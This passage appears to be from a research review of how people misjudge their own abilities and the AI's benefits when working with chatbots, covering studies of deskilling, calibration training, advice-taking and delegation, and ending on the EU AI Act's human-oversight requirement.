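The same review found that developers often had a low opinion of the AI even when they reported gains from using it. METR's developers were also wary of the AI's work, and three quarters of them said they read every line of code it wrote. They still misjudged how it affected their time. Evidently, people can be sceptical of an AI's answers and still overrate its benefits.

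Novices may misjudge quality as well. The survey of scientists describes research in which beginners who programmed with AI greatly overestimated how well they understood the code it wrote and how well they could program. Long before chatbots, spreadsheet users made the related mistake of putting too much faith in values the software had filled in for them.

METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the benefits of AI instead of relying on the people who use it. Managers can see the review queue as well as the code, so they may be better able to judge the overall effect. But people further from the work aren't necessarily more accurate. In the 2025 trial, the economists and machine-learning experts were less accurate than the developers, even though they had details of the study and were offered money for a good forecast.

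## Can people tell what they could do without the AI?

People often can't tell, but it isn't clear that AI is the reason. Students in one experiment didn't notice that practising with a chatbot had left them worse at maths, and students in another didn't notice that studying with one had taught them more.

A person can correctly judge how well she did with an AI and still be wrong about how well she would have done without it. Suppose a student answers 20 questions with a chatbot, gets 16 right and guesses that she got 16. She also thinks she would have got 14 right alone, when she would have got 9. Her estimate of the joint score is correct, but she credits herself with five right answers that she needed the chatbot to get.

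The ChatGPT users in the law-school experiments don't seem to have mistaken ChatGPT's ability for their own to any great extent. In Study 1, they guessed that they would have got 11.6 questions right without it, two fewer than the unaided group in Study 2 believed they had got. If they had made this mistake, we would expect their guess to be the higher one, but the comparison is loose because only the ChatGPT users had to imagine working alone.

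Using AI can also change what people can later do without it. Three claims each need their own evidence: that people's unaided skill fell, that they failed to notice, and that AI use caused them to fail to notice.

### Search engines, hints and videos

Before chatbots, psychologists had found that outside help can make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on internet search. In the basic design, some participants used the internet to answer questions such as why golf balls have dimples, and others answered without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions. People who had searched rated themselves higher, although nothing they had looked up would help with those questions.

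The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and the content they read. It also appeared when people searched and found nothing useful, so the act of searching seems to matter more than what people find.

An article from the British Psychological Society suggests that participants may have been rating what they could look up, in which case they weren't wrong. After looking up the golf-ball question, the article's writer didn't feel like an authority on American food, but did remember that they could learn about it with a click. Fisher and colleagues tested whether people had misunderstood the rating question in this kind of way, and concluded that they hadn't. In another experiment, people who had searched expected more activity in their own brains while they answered unrelated questions, which is hard to explain if they were rating what they could look up.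 Because these results are ratings rather than test scores, they show that confidence rose but not how far it exceeded what people could explain.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. Across four experiments, people who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so reading a good explanation can't account for the whole effect.

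Other kinds of help can also mislead people about what they could do alone. In *Harder Than You Think* (2021), Fisher and Oppenheimer describe eight experiments with 2,440 online participants on a range of mental tasks, including memory tests. People were better calibrated when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. Both conditions probably make the help easier to notice. If so, a chatbot that people have to open and question should mislead them less than software that completes their sentences before they have thought of an ending. But a chatbot also answers within seconds, which should make its help harder to separate from their own thinking.

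Watching someone else do a task can have a similar effect. Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done* describes research in which the more often people watched a skill being performed, the surer they became that they could do it, but they didn't get any better at it. A student who reads one worked solution after another from a chatbot may likewise grow more confident without getting better at solving the problems.

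### Does unaided skill fall?

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam without any help. During practice, one group also had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A second group had a version of GPT-4 instructed, with teachers' input, to give hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

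Students with the plain chatbot got 48% higher grades than the control group on the practice problems but 17% lower grades on the exam. Students with the hint-giving version got 127% higher grades in practice but scored about the same as the control group on the exam. Neither group's practice grades showed how well students could do without AI. Students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, which probably explains much of the harm.

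In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop after only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem, and in the fraction experiments they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, any of which they could skip.

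| | Right, after AI | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. Experiment 2 fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

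People are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had more practice because they had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Some of the AI group may also have lost patience, and nobody earned anything for a right answer. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so giving up could account for as much as half of the gap in Experiment 2. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder.

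How people used the AI seems to matter. In Experiment 2, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65% afterwards. Those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, almost the same as the control group. The two kinds of user had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI and forbade the rest. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Some of the AI group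 broke the rules during this test, which might explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, the control group scored 50.0% and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, a difference only just small enough to be plausibly due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29).

Study time may partly explain the conflict. Both groups in that experiment studied for about as long, but a student using a chatbot at home can finish early. TechBriefly's *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams* (2026) reports on a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students. Students who adopted AI spent about 30% less time on homework and got 18% higher marks for it, but their monthly exam scores fell by about 20% within six months. Around 80% of the loss came from students who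 finished their homework unusually fast. According to Contractor and Reyes, AI users did just as well in exams as other students when they spent as long on their homework. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so those who rushed may have been weaker or busier students.

People may also be practising less in general. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) reports on college students using ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. Their time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

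### Do people notice?

In an earlier version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues report that the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot as a crutch didn't perceive any reduction in their learning or later performance. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students with AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

The students would have found the loss hard to notice. A student who scored 50 in the exam after practising with the chatbot would have had to know that she would have scored about 60 after practising alone. She took only one version of the exam, so she had nothing to compare her score with. METR's programmers had the same difficulty when they estimated how long a job would have taken without AI. A student who doesn't notice the loss can still have a good idea of which exam questions she got wrong.

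Liu and colleagues report no self-estimates, so their experiments don't show whether people noticed. The extra skipping could mean that participants sensed they would struggle, or only that they couldn't be bothered. Liu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people who never work alone never find out what they are capable of, but their experiments didn't test this.

Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of a topic out of 10 before and after studying it. Students in the AI group failed to notice their extra improvement. The control group's ratings rose from 1.6 to 4.8, and the AI group's rose by almost exactly as much, although the AI group later did better on the test.

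After the second test, a week later, students estimated their own score and what they would have scored in the other group. They also estimated the effect on other students.

| | AI allowed while studying | AI forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Believed own score | 37.2% | 37.8% |
| Actual score | 52–54% | 50.0% |
| Believed gain from AI, for oneself | 3.0 points | 25.5 points |
| Believed gain from AI, for others | 11.2 points | 14.2 points |
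| Measured gain | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

(The range for the AI group's score depends on whether one adjusts for small differences between the groups.)

Both groups thought they had done much worse than they had. Perhaps they counted only the answers they knew and forgot about lucky guesses, which raise scores on a multiple-choice test. Students had got 30% right before they studied the topic.

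On average, students who had been allowed AI were about right about how much it had helped them. Contractor and Reyes take this as a sign that access to AI brings beliefs closer to the truth. But the measured gain is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.3 to 8.1 points (calculated here from the reported p-value). Many students answered that AI had made no difference, and an average of 3 points doesn't mean that the students AI helped knew it had helped them. The students who had been allowed AI also thought it had helped others almost four times as much as it had helped them.

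The control group's guess of 25.5 points is far too high under any reading of the results. Some of those students may have thought the question was about having AI during the test rather than while they studied. If they understood the question, then people who haven't used AI for a task can hugely overestimate how much it would teach them.

### Does AI keep people from noticing?

The Turkish experiment had a randomly chosen control group, so it gives some evidence on whether AI causes people to misjudge their unaided ability. If the students with the chatbot thought they had done as well as everyone else but scored 17% lower, AI made them more overconfident about what they could do alone.

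But this could happen even if AI didn't change how they judged themselves, because self-estimates follow scores only loosely. If a student's guesses changed as little with her score as those of the unaided group in the second law-school experiment, a drop in her score from 10 to 8.3 out of 20 would lower her guess by only half a question. A change that small would be easy to miss in a survey, and she would look more overconfident only because she had learned less.

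*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) comes closer to testing the causal claim. In two laboratory experiments, 176 students in Germany, nearly all of them beginners or close to it, studied basic Python programming through 45 minutes of explanations and exercises. About half, chosen at random, could use GPT-3.5 during the exercises. Everyone took a 20-question test without AI before and after the session, then rated how much they had learned on a five-point scale.

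Access to the chatbot had no clear effect on how much students learned. However, among students who had improved by the same amount, those with the chatbot rated their learning 0.34 points higher (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.66). In the same analysis, each additional question of real improvement went with a rating 0.15 points higher. Access to the chatbot therefore raised students' ratings of their learning about as much as learning to solve two more questions did.

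This is the most direct evidence that AI itself inflates people's view of what they have learned, and it isn't strong. Lehmann and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The software showed students when they had solved a question, even in the final test, so they knew roughly how they had done and probably weren't wrong about their scores. They may have overestimated their progress, or a more enjoyable lesson may have felt more productive. In the undergraduate experiment, AI raised students' enjoyment by 11%. Two participants said they had learned nothing because they had relied on the chatbot too much, so the illusion wasn't universal.

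Two other randomised comparisons found small differences in opposite directions. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had practised with the ordinary assistant were slightly more confident relative to their unaided scores than people who had practised alone. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had been allowed AI underestimated their scores by 15 to 17 points and those who had not by about 12, so AI made students slightly less confident relative to what they could do. Both differences are what we would expect if AI changed people's scores but not their guesses.

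That pattern would also fit the Turkish results. AI would make people overconfident where it harms their learning and underconfident where it helps, without changing how they judge themselves. Koch's decoupling proposal makes the stronger prediction that people's opinion of their own ability rises with the quality of their AI-assisted work. Only the Python result favours that prediction.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four kinds of AI help among 85 participants. Those with a standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. Those who had to explain the material as if to their future selves judged their understanding most accurately, and those given guided hints learned the most. The experiment shows that the AI's design affects both learning and self-assessment, but because everyone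 had AI, it doesn't show whether people would have judged themselves better without it.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) examined whether people know how much an AI influenced them. In an experiment, 342 Chinese undergraduates answered each question alone before consulting ChatGPT, so they could see whether they had changed their minds. Even so, students who weren't also prompted to stop and reflect gave reports of their reliance on ChatGPT that matched their behaviour less well than those of students who were. They were also more inclined to take credit for right answers and blame something else for wrong ones. People often do this without AI too, but when they use a chatbot, it could mislead them about what they can do alone.

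### Does it matter if the AI is always there?

Someone who always has a chatbot may reasonably care more about what she can do with it than without it. Few people worry that they have forgotten long division. *Designing Against Deskilling* similarly argues that handing over work isn't harmful in itself and can free people to think about something else. The harm comes from handing over what the task was meant to teach. An adult who wants a correct invoice loses little by letting software do the fractions, but a child who never learns fractions may not be able to learn algebra.

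People still need to check an AI's work even if it never goes offline. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of a company's cases right and a reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes. Then 2% of the cases go out wrong. If her skills fade until she catches only 20%, that rises to 4%. With a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, the same loss of skill would raise the error rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Losing this skill therefore matters less as AI improves, except where a single mistake could do serious harm.

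People also have to work without the AI during outages. Lehmann and colleagues matched ChatGPT outages to the homework records of 113 graduate students to estimate how copying from ChatGPT affected later work. The more students had relied on its solutions, the worse they did on subsequent questions. Bastani and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study of experienced doctors who had used AI for months to help them find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found fewer than they had before they started using it.

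In cases like these, knowing about a loss of skill can prevent much of the damage. A reviewer who realises that she now misses most mistakes can ask a colleague to look at the important cases, and a hospital that knows its doctors are out of practice can schedule sessions without AI. If they believe nothing has changed, they have no reason to take these steps. Fisher describes a flight without Wi-Fi as a rude awakening to how little of our everyday knowledge is our own. That discovery is only a nuisance on a plane, but a doctor may make it in the middle of a procedure.

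## Does better self-knowledge improve decisions, and can it be taught?

People can learn to give better-calibrated confidence ratings, at least for the rest of an experiment, and those who do also tend to make better decisions with AI. But better self-knowledge may not be the reason. Some of the training also makes people better at the task, and much of it lowers their confidence overall without doing much to help them find their mistakes.

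### When self-confidence matters

Suppose a person answers a two-option question, sees an AI's answer, and then decides whether to change her own.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | They agree, so her confidence makes little difference | High confidence helps her keep her answer |
| She is wrong | Low confidence helps her switch | They agree, and only doubt would make her check further |

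Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 40 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of them and she is right on the other 15. She gets 15 right if she is too confident to ever switch to the AI's answer, and 25 if she always switches. To get more than 25, she has to feel surer on the 15 questions she got right than on the 25 she got wrong, which takes metacognitive sensitivity. If she is equally confident on all 40, lowering her confidence can raise her score from 15 to 25, but no higher.

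People's opinion of the AI also affects how much they delegate to it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in themselves handed fewer tasks to the AI, even after controlling for how accurate they thought it was. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy had the larger effect.

### Do overconfident people use AI too little?

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports the experiment that Koch cites as evidence that overconfident people reject good advice. In the experiment, 249 people answered two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was right about two thirds of the time, and could then change their own. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. The table shows results for the first set.

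| Self-estimate | Final answers right | Switched when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% |

People who overestimated their scores followed the AI least and did worst, which fits the idea that overconfidence makes people trust an AI too little.

But the cause and effect could run the other way. Suppose everyone guesses they got four out of six questions right. Someone who rejects good advice and gets two right has overestimated her score, while someone who takes the advice and gets five right has underestimated hers. The pattern in the table would then appear even if confidence had no effect on whether people followed the AI. Measuring confidence and reliance on separate questions would avoid this problem.

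He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-estimates. Between the two sets of questions, about half the participants got a tutorial of four practice questions, with the right answers and explanations of their mistakes. Among the 87 tutored people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their self-estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves became slightly more accurate at the task (46% to 51%, which could be chance), but the underestimators got much worse (73% to 55%).

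The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing one of its mistakes. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. People whose scores beat their own guesses had probably been lucky, and were unlikely to be as lucky on a second set. He and colleagues found no clear effect on accuracy or reliance when they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who hadn't. Highlighting the words the AI had relied on didn't help either.

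They also calculate that better self-assessment explains 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. But they measure self-assessment as the estimate minus the score, so a higher score changes both quantities.

### Training people to judge their own answers

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people guessed from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 94 participants in Study 1 judged 20 profiles. For each profile, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the answer of a conventional prediction program that was right on 15 of the 20, and then made a final choice.

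People with a larger calibration error made more mistakes both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Ma and colleagues call the first kind of mistake under-reliance and the second over-reliance. But they counted every wrong final answer, so someone who is bad at guessing incomes scores high on both measures and probably has a larger calibration error too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these measures depend on how well people do alone, and that the correlations don't prove that poor calibration causes poor reliance.

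In Study 2, 241 people worked without AI. The researchers compared a control group with groups using three methods:

- **Considering the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, people named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting.** People could bet up to ten coins on each answer, and 200 coins were worth a dollar.
- **Feedback.** People first judged 20 extra profiles. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

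Considering the opposite and feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting didn't clearly do so. The payment rule may be why. If a person has a probability p of being right and bets x coins, her expected gain is

$$px - (1-p)x = (2p-1)x$$

Anyone who is more than 50% sure should bet all ten coins. Someone who is 55% sure should therefore bet as much as someone who is 95% sure, so the bets gave people little reason to work out how sure they were.

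All three methods made people more accurate at guessing incomes, perhaps by making them think harder. Calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises, so the calibration results are harder to interpret. The feedback group also had 20 more practice questions than any other group, so practice may explain some of its improvement.

Study 3 tested the feedback training with the AI present. Of 117 participants, 57 had the training, and everyone saw the AI's confidence in each answer. Trained people were better calibrated, made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, and ended with more right answers, but they made about as many mistakes as untrained people when the AI was wrong.

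But the trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's answers, compared with 75% for the AI. Seeing those answers didn't clearly help them. On profiles where people initially disagreed with the AI, trained people were not clearly more accurate than untrained people. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from better guesses about income rather than better use of the AI.

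When trained people disagreed with the AI, they sided with whichever of the two was more confident more often than untrained people did. This is a sensible rule, but it fails when the AI is confident and wrong, or hesitant and right. In those cases, the trained group made more mistakes than the untrained group. Such cases occur even when the AI is well calibrated. In Study 1, the researchers chose 20 profiles on which the AI was well calibrated, and it was still hesitant but right on six and confident but wrong on one.

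### Explanations that lower confidence

Learning how an AI works can also change how people see themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of flats. They could predict each price themselves or hand the task to an AI without seeing its answer. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group studied graphs showing how features such as floor space and year of construction affected the AI's predictions. In a second experiment, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans.

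| | Agents, no graphs | Agents, graphs | Finance, no graphs | Finance, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Joint result | €335,000 average error | €184,000 average error | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

The estate agents became less overconfident mainly because their confidence fell from 54% to 44%. With the graphs, 14% of their own predictions were within 10% of the listing price, compared with 11% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

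The joint result improved partly because agents handed over more flats to a better predictor, 54% instead of 41%. This change alone would have reduced the overall error to about €290,000, assuming the average errors on kept and handed-over flats stayed the same (calculated here from the reported averages). The error actually fell to €184,000, which suggests that agents with the graphs were also better at choosing which flats to keep, although a few badly misjudged luxury flats could move these averages a lot.

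The agents still did much worse than the AI would have done alone, with an average error of €114,000.

The researchers attribute 23% of the rise in delegation to better calibration and, in a separate analysis, 31% to greater trust in the AI. These shares depend on assumptions about what else the graphs changed, because the researchers randomly assigned the graphs but not the agents' confidence. They also checked whether the graphs had simply taught agents to price flats. Each agent had to decide whether to hand over one flat before seeing its details. The graphs made no difference to agents' errors on the flats they kept this way.

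The loan experiment also measured participants' confidence in each case. The researchers used an earlier group's results to sort the loans into easy and hard. That group had predicted correctly 80.5% of the time on the easy loans and 46.2% of the time on the hard ones.

| | Confidence, no graphs | Confidence, graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy loans | 69.8 | 66.2 |
| Hard loans | 67.5 | 61.0 |

Without the graphs, people were only 2.3 points more confident about easy loans than hard ones. With them, the gap was 5.2 points, which was still small compared with the 34-point difference in accuracy. The graphs made people's confidence slightly more sensitive to difficulty, but they mainly lowered confidence on all loans, including easy ones, where people were already underconfident.

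Confidence fell mostly among people who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own. This may be why the result is the opposite of Steyvers and colleagues' earlier finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers. An explanation of a single answer gives people reasons to believe it, whereas a description of the AI's general method, shown before they see any answer to the case, may remind them of things they had overlooked.

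### Payment, feedback and answering first

Paying people seems to increase their effort but not their self-knowledge. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered money for right answers, people with AI answered more accurately, and when Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, people rejected more bad advice. But when Fernandes and colleagues promised ChatGPT users a bonus for accurate self-estimates, they overestimated their scores about as much as users in the study without a bonus.

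Telling people the right answers may not be enough to improve their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that neither feedback on answers nor payment by a rule like the Brier score improves it. The feedback Ma and colleagues gave did work, perhaps because it compared people's confidence with their accuracy.

Another common proposal is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first, ask for the AI's advice or wait for it. All three worked better than simple explanations. The experiment leaves open whether people also judged their own work more accurately.

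Answering first may also make people stick to their own answers. The participants in *Knowing About Knowing* always answered first, and when the AI disagreed they switched only 45% of the time. They got 57% of the questions right over the two sets, while the AI alone would have got 67%. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it can't show whether answering first caused this.

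A different kind of feedback tells people how they have been using the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised fractions, most with an assistant that gave hints by default and full solutions on request. Between exercises, some participants read a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to think about how well they understood the material. Some could also earn ten points for a right answer with no more than general guidance, but only one point if they had asked for the full solution.

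The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full solution (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If 70% of answers would have been right without the messages, about 78% would be right with them. The points had no clear effect on either outcome. People who read the messages learned more about fractions, but they didn't become detectably better at judging how well they knew fractions.

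### Why a well-calibrated AI doesn't make people well calibrated

In Study 1 of Ma and colleagues, 50 of the 94 participants were shown how confident the AI was in its answers, and its confidence was well calibrated. Their own confidence was no better calibrated than that of the other 44, and their final answers were no more accurate. They made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong but more when it was right, perhaps because they had become more sceptical of all its advice.

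One reason is that the AI's figure describes the AI, so a user can't work out from it how likely her own answer is to be right unless she knows how her ability compares with the AI's on that kind of question.

Another explanation is that the AI's confidence figure leaves out any information the user has and the AI lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one experiment in which people did better when the AI's confidence was skewed than when it was calibrated, and another in which showing confidence helped equally whether or not it was calibrated. They credit the explanation to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who developed it in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023).

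In an invented example, an AI estimates from test results how likely patients are to have an illness. A doctor sees the same results but has also talked to the patients.

| | AI gives 60% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks patient is probably ill | 36 of 40 are ill (90%) | 35 of 50 are ill (70%) |
| Doctor has doubts | 24 of 60 are ill (40%) | 45 of 50 are ill (90%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 are ill | 80 of 100 are ill |

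The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the patients it gives a 60% chance of being ill are ill, and so are 80% of those it gives an 80% chance. Yet among the patients the doctor thinks are ill, those the AI puts at 80% are less likely to be ill than those it puts at 60%. If she reasonably becomes more confident when the AI's estimate is higher, she will be wrong more often.

The proposed solution is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In this example, the AI would show 90% or 40% instead of 60%, depending on the doctor's confidence. The AI needs her confidence level before it gives its figure, as well as records of how often patients were ill at each level.

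Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four real decision tasks and found that people tended to make better decisions on tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. A later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), deliberately varied this alignment in a guessing game. In theory, poor alignment limits how well a person and an AI can perform together, but in this game the limits hardly differed between the groups.

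Multicalibration adapts the AI to the user but doesn't change her self-knowledge. A badly calibrated AI may work better for teaching her. In the experiment for *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each, practised with an AI's predictions, and then took a test without answers or predictions.

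Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which was right 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of which were close to certain, and a third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group with the overcautious AI became better calibrated. The calibration part of their Brier score, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. On the researchers' fitted curve, when these participants said 90%, the true figure was about 68% at the start and about 77% by the end. The other two groups' calibration didn't improve, although they had also seen 100 right answers and could win a bonus based on their Brier scores in the test.

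A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to sound nearly certain most of the time. Novices who are right about 70% of the time will be badly overconfident if they copy that confidence, so the overcautious AI's lower confidence happened to be better for them to copy. *As Confidence Aligns* similarly found that most people's confidence moved towards the AI's and away from their own accuracy.

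The participants seem mainly to have learned to give less extreme numbers. They didn't clearly improve more than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells, and accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups. Telling participants to be less certain might have worked as well, but no group received only that instruction. An underconfident expert who copied the same AI would presumably become even less confident.

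Teaching and assisting can also conflict. Estimates that understate how likely the AI is to be correct may help a novice judge her own work later, but if she uses them to make a decision now, she may reject advice she should take.

### When people have the facts and still decide badly

Even complete information about oneself and an adviser isn't enough for good decisions. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each worked with seven advisers in turn, including one who was more accurate than the participant and one who was equally accurate but more confident.

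In the first experiment, people had to learn what each adviser was like from feedback. In the second, the researchers also told them how accurate and confident both they and the adviser were. In both, people followed good advisers more than bad ones, but they gained much less than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have.

Participants gave their own opinions too much weight and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular answer. The loss was especially large with better advisers, which is a worrying sign for people who work with very capable AI. The size of the loss was related to participants' own calibration and sensitivity, so self-knowledge may matter, but giving people their statistics doesn't seem to be a substitute for it.

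An alternative is to let the AI decide who handles each case. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* found in experiments that people and an AI classified items better together than the AI did alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to pass to the person. People chose badly when they decided what to pass to the AI, even though they tried hard to follow a strategy the researchers gave them. A dislike of algorithms didn't explain their poor choices.

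When a system assigns each case to either a person or an AI, the system has to judge the person's abilities, rather than the person judging her own. Nalisnick and colleagues show mathematically that the system has to identify where she is better than the AI and where she is worse. That gets harder as she becomes more expert, and it becomes impossible when she relies on information the system can't see, such as what a patient told her.

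A formula that merges the two opinions loses part of what the doctor knows if she reports only "ill" or "not ill", because her answer counts the same whether she was 55% or 95% sure. Asking for her confidence would help only if her confidence is reliable, and even then it might not be enough. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated forecasts, apart from trivial ones, can do worse than both forecasts. This includes the rule of following whoever is more confident.

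### What the training costs and whether it lasts

The methods differ in what they improve and what they demand of people.

| Method | Improved | No clear effect on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on one's confidence | Calibration, accuracy | Mistakes when the AI is wrong | 20 practice questions with known answers |
| Considering the opposite | Calibration, accuracy without AI | (not tested with AI) | More effort on every question |
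| Betting | Accuracy without AI | Calibration | Money for the bets |
| Graphs of the AI's method | Calibration, choice of cases to hand over | Skill at the task | Too little confidence on easy cases |
| Feedback on one's AI use | Later accuracy without AI | Calibration, sensitivity | Messages between exercises |
| Overcautious AI | Calibration | Sensitivity, accuracy | The figures understate how good the AI is |

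In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who had to consider the opposite found the task more complicated and mentally demanding, and they seemed to like it less. Betting and feedback didn't make the experience worse than the control group's, but the feedback session doubled the number of profiles people had to judge after the warm-up.

Users may not see why they should work on their calibration. In Study 2, the control group had the worst calibration but was more convinced that its confidence was appropriate than the groups that had considered the opposite or received feedback.

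Feedback also requires known correct answers, which exist for an income survey but not for most emails and reports. Twenty questions are too few to give one person reliable feedback. Ma and colleagues divided each participant's answers into five bins by confidence, or about four answers per bin, so a perfectly calibrated person could easily appear overconfident on her chart and then try to correct a fault she doesn't have. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that conventional calibration training often takes 100 or more judgements to measure a person's errors before teaching can start, and often needs an expert teacher and several sessions.

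None of these experiments showed an effect that lasted for weeks or carried over to a different kind of task. This matters because lowering confidence across the board is right only at a certain level of difficulty. Someone who learns on hard questions to take 15 points off her confidence will be underconfident when the questions get easier, or when a better AI starts answering them.

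## Should AI systems be tested for this before deployment?

Testing makes sense where a mistake the user misses could do serious harm, as in medicine. For general chatbots, there is a fair case for asking developers to publish results, but not for requiring every system to pass a test before release. So far, neither the EU's main rule on human oversight of AI nor US draft guidance on medical AI calls for any measure of how well users judge their own work.

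### What regulators ask for

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). Developers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

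People can know about automation bias without knowing when they are giving in to it. A recruiter could pass a quiz on the subject and still be 95% sure of a wrong recommendation. Article 14 doesn't set a test for either kind of knowledge. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how difficult it is to enforce the awareness requirement. It also argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

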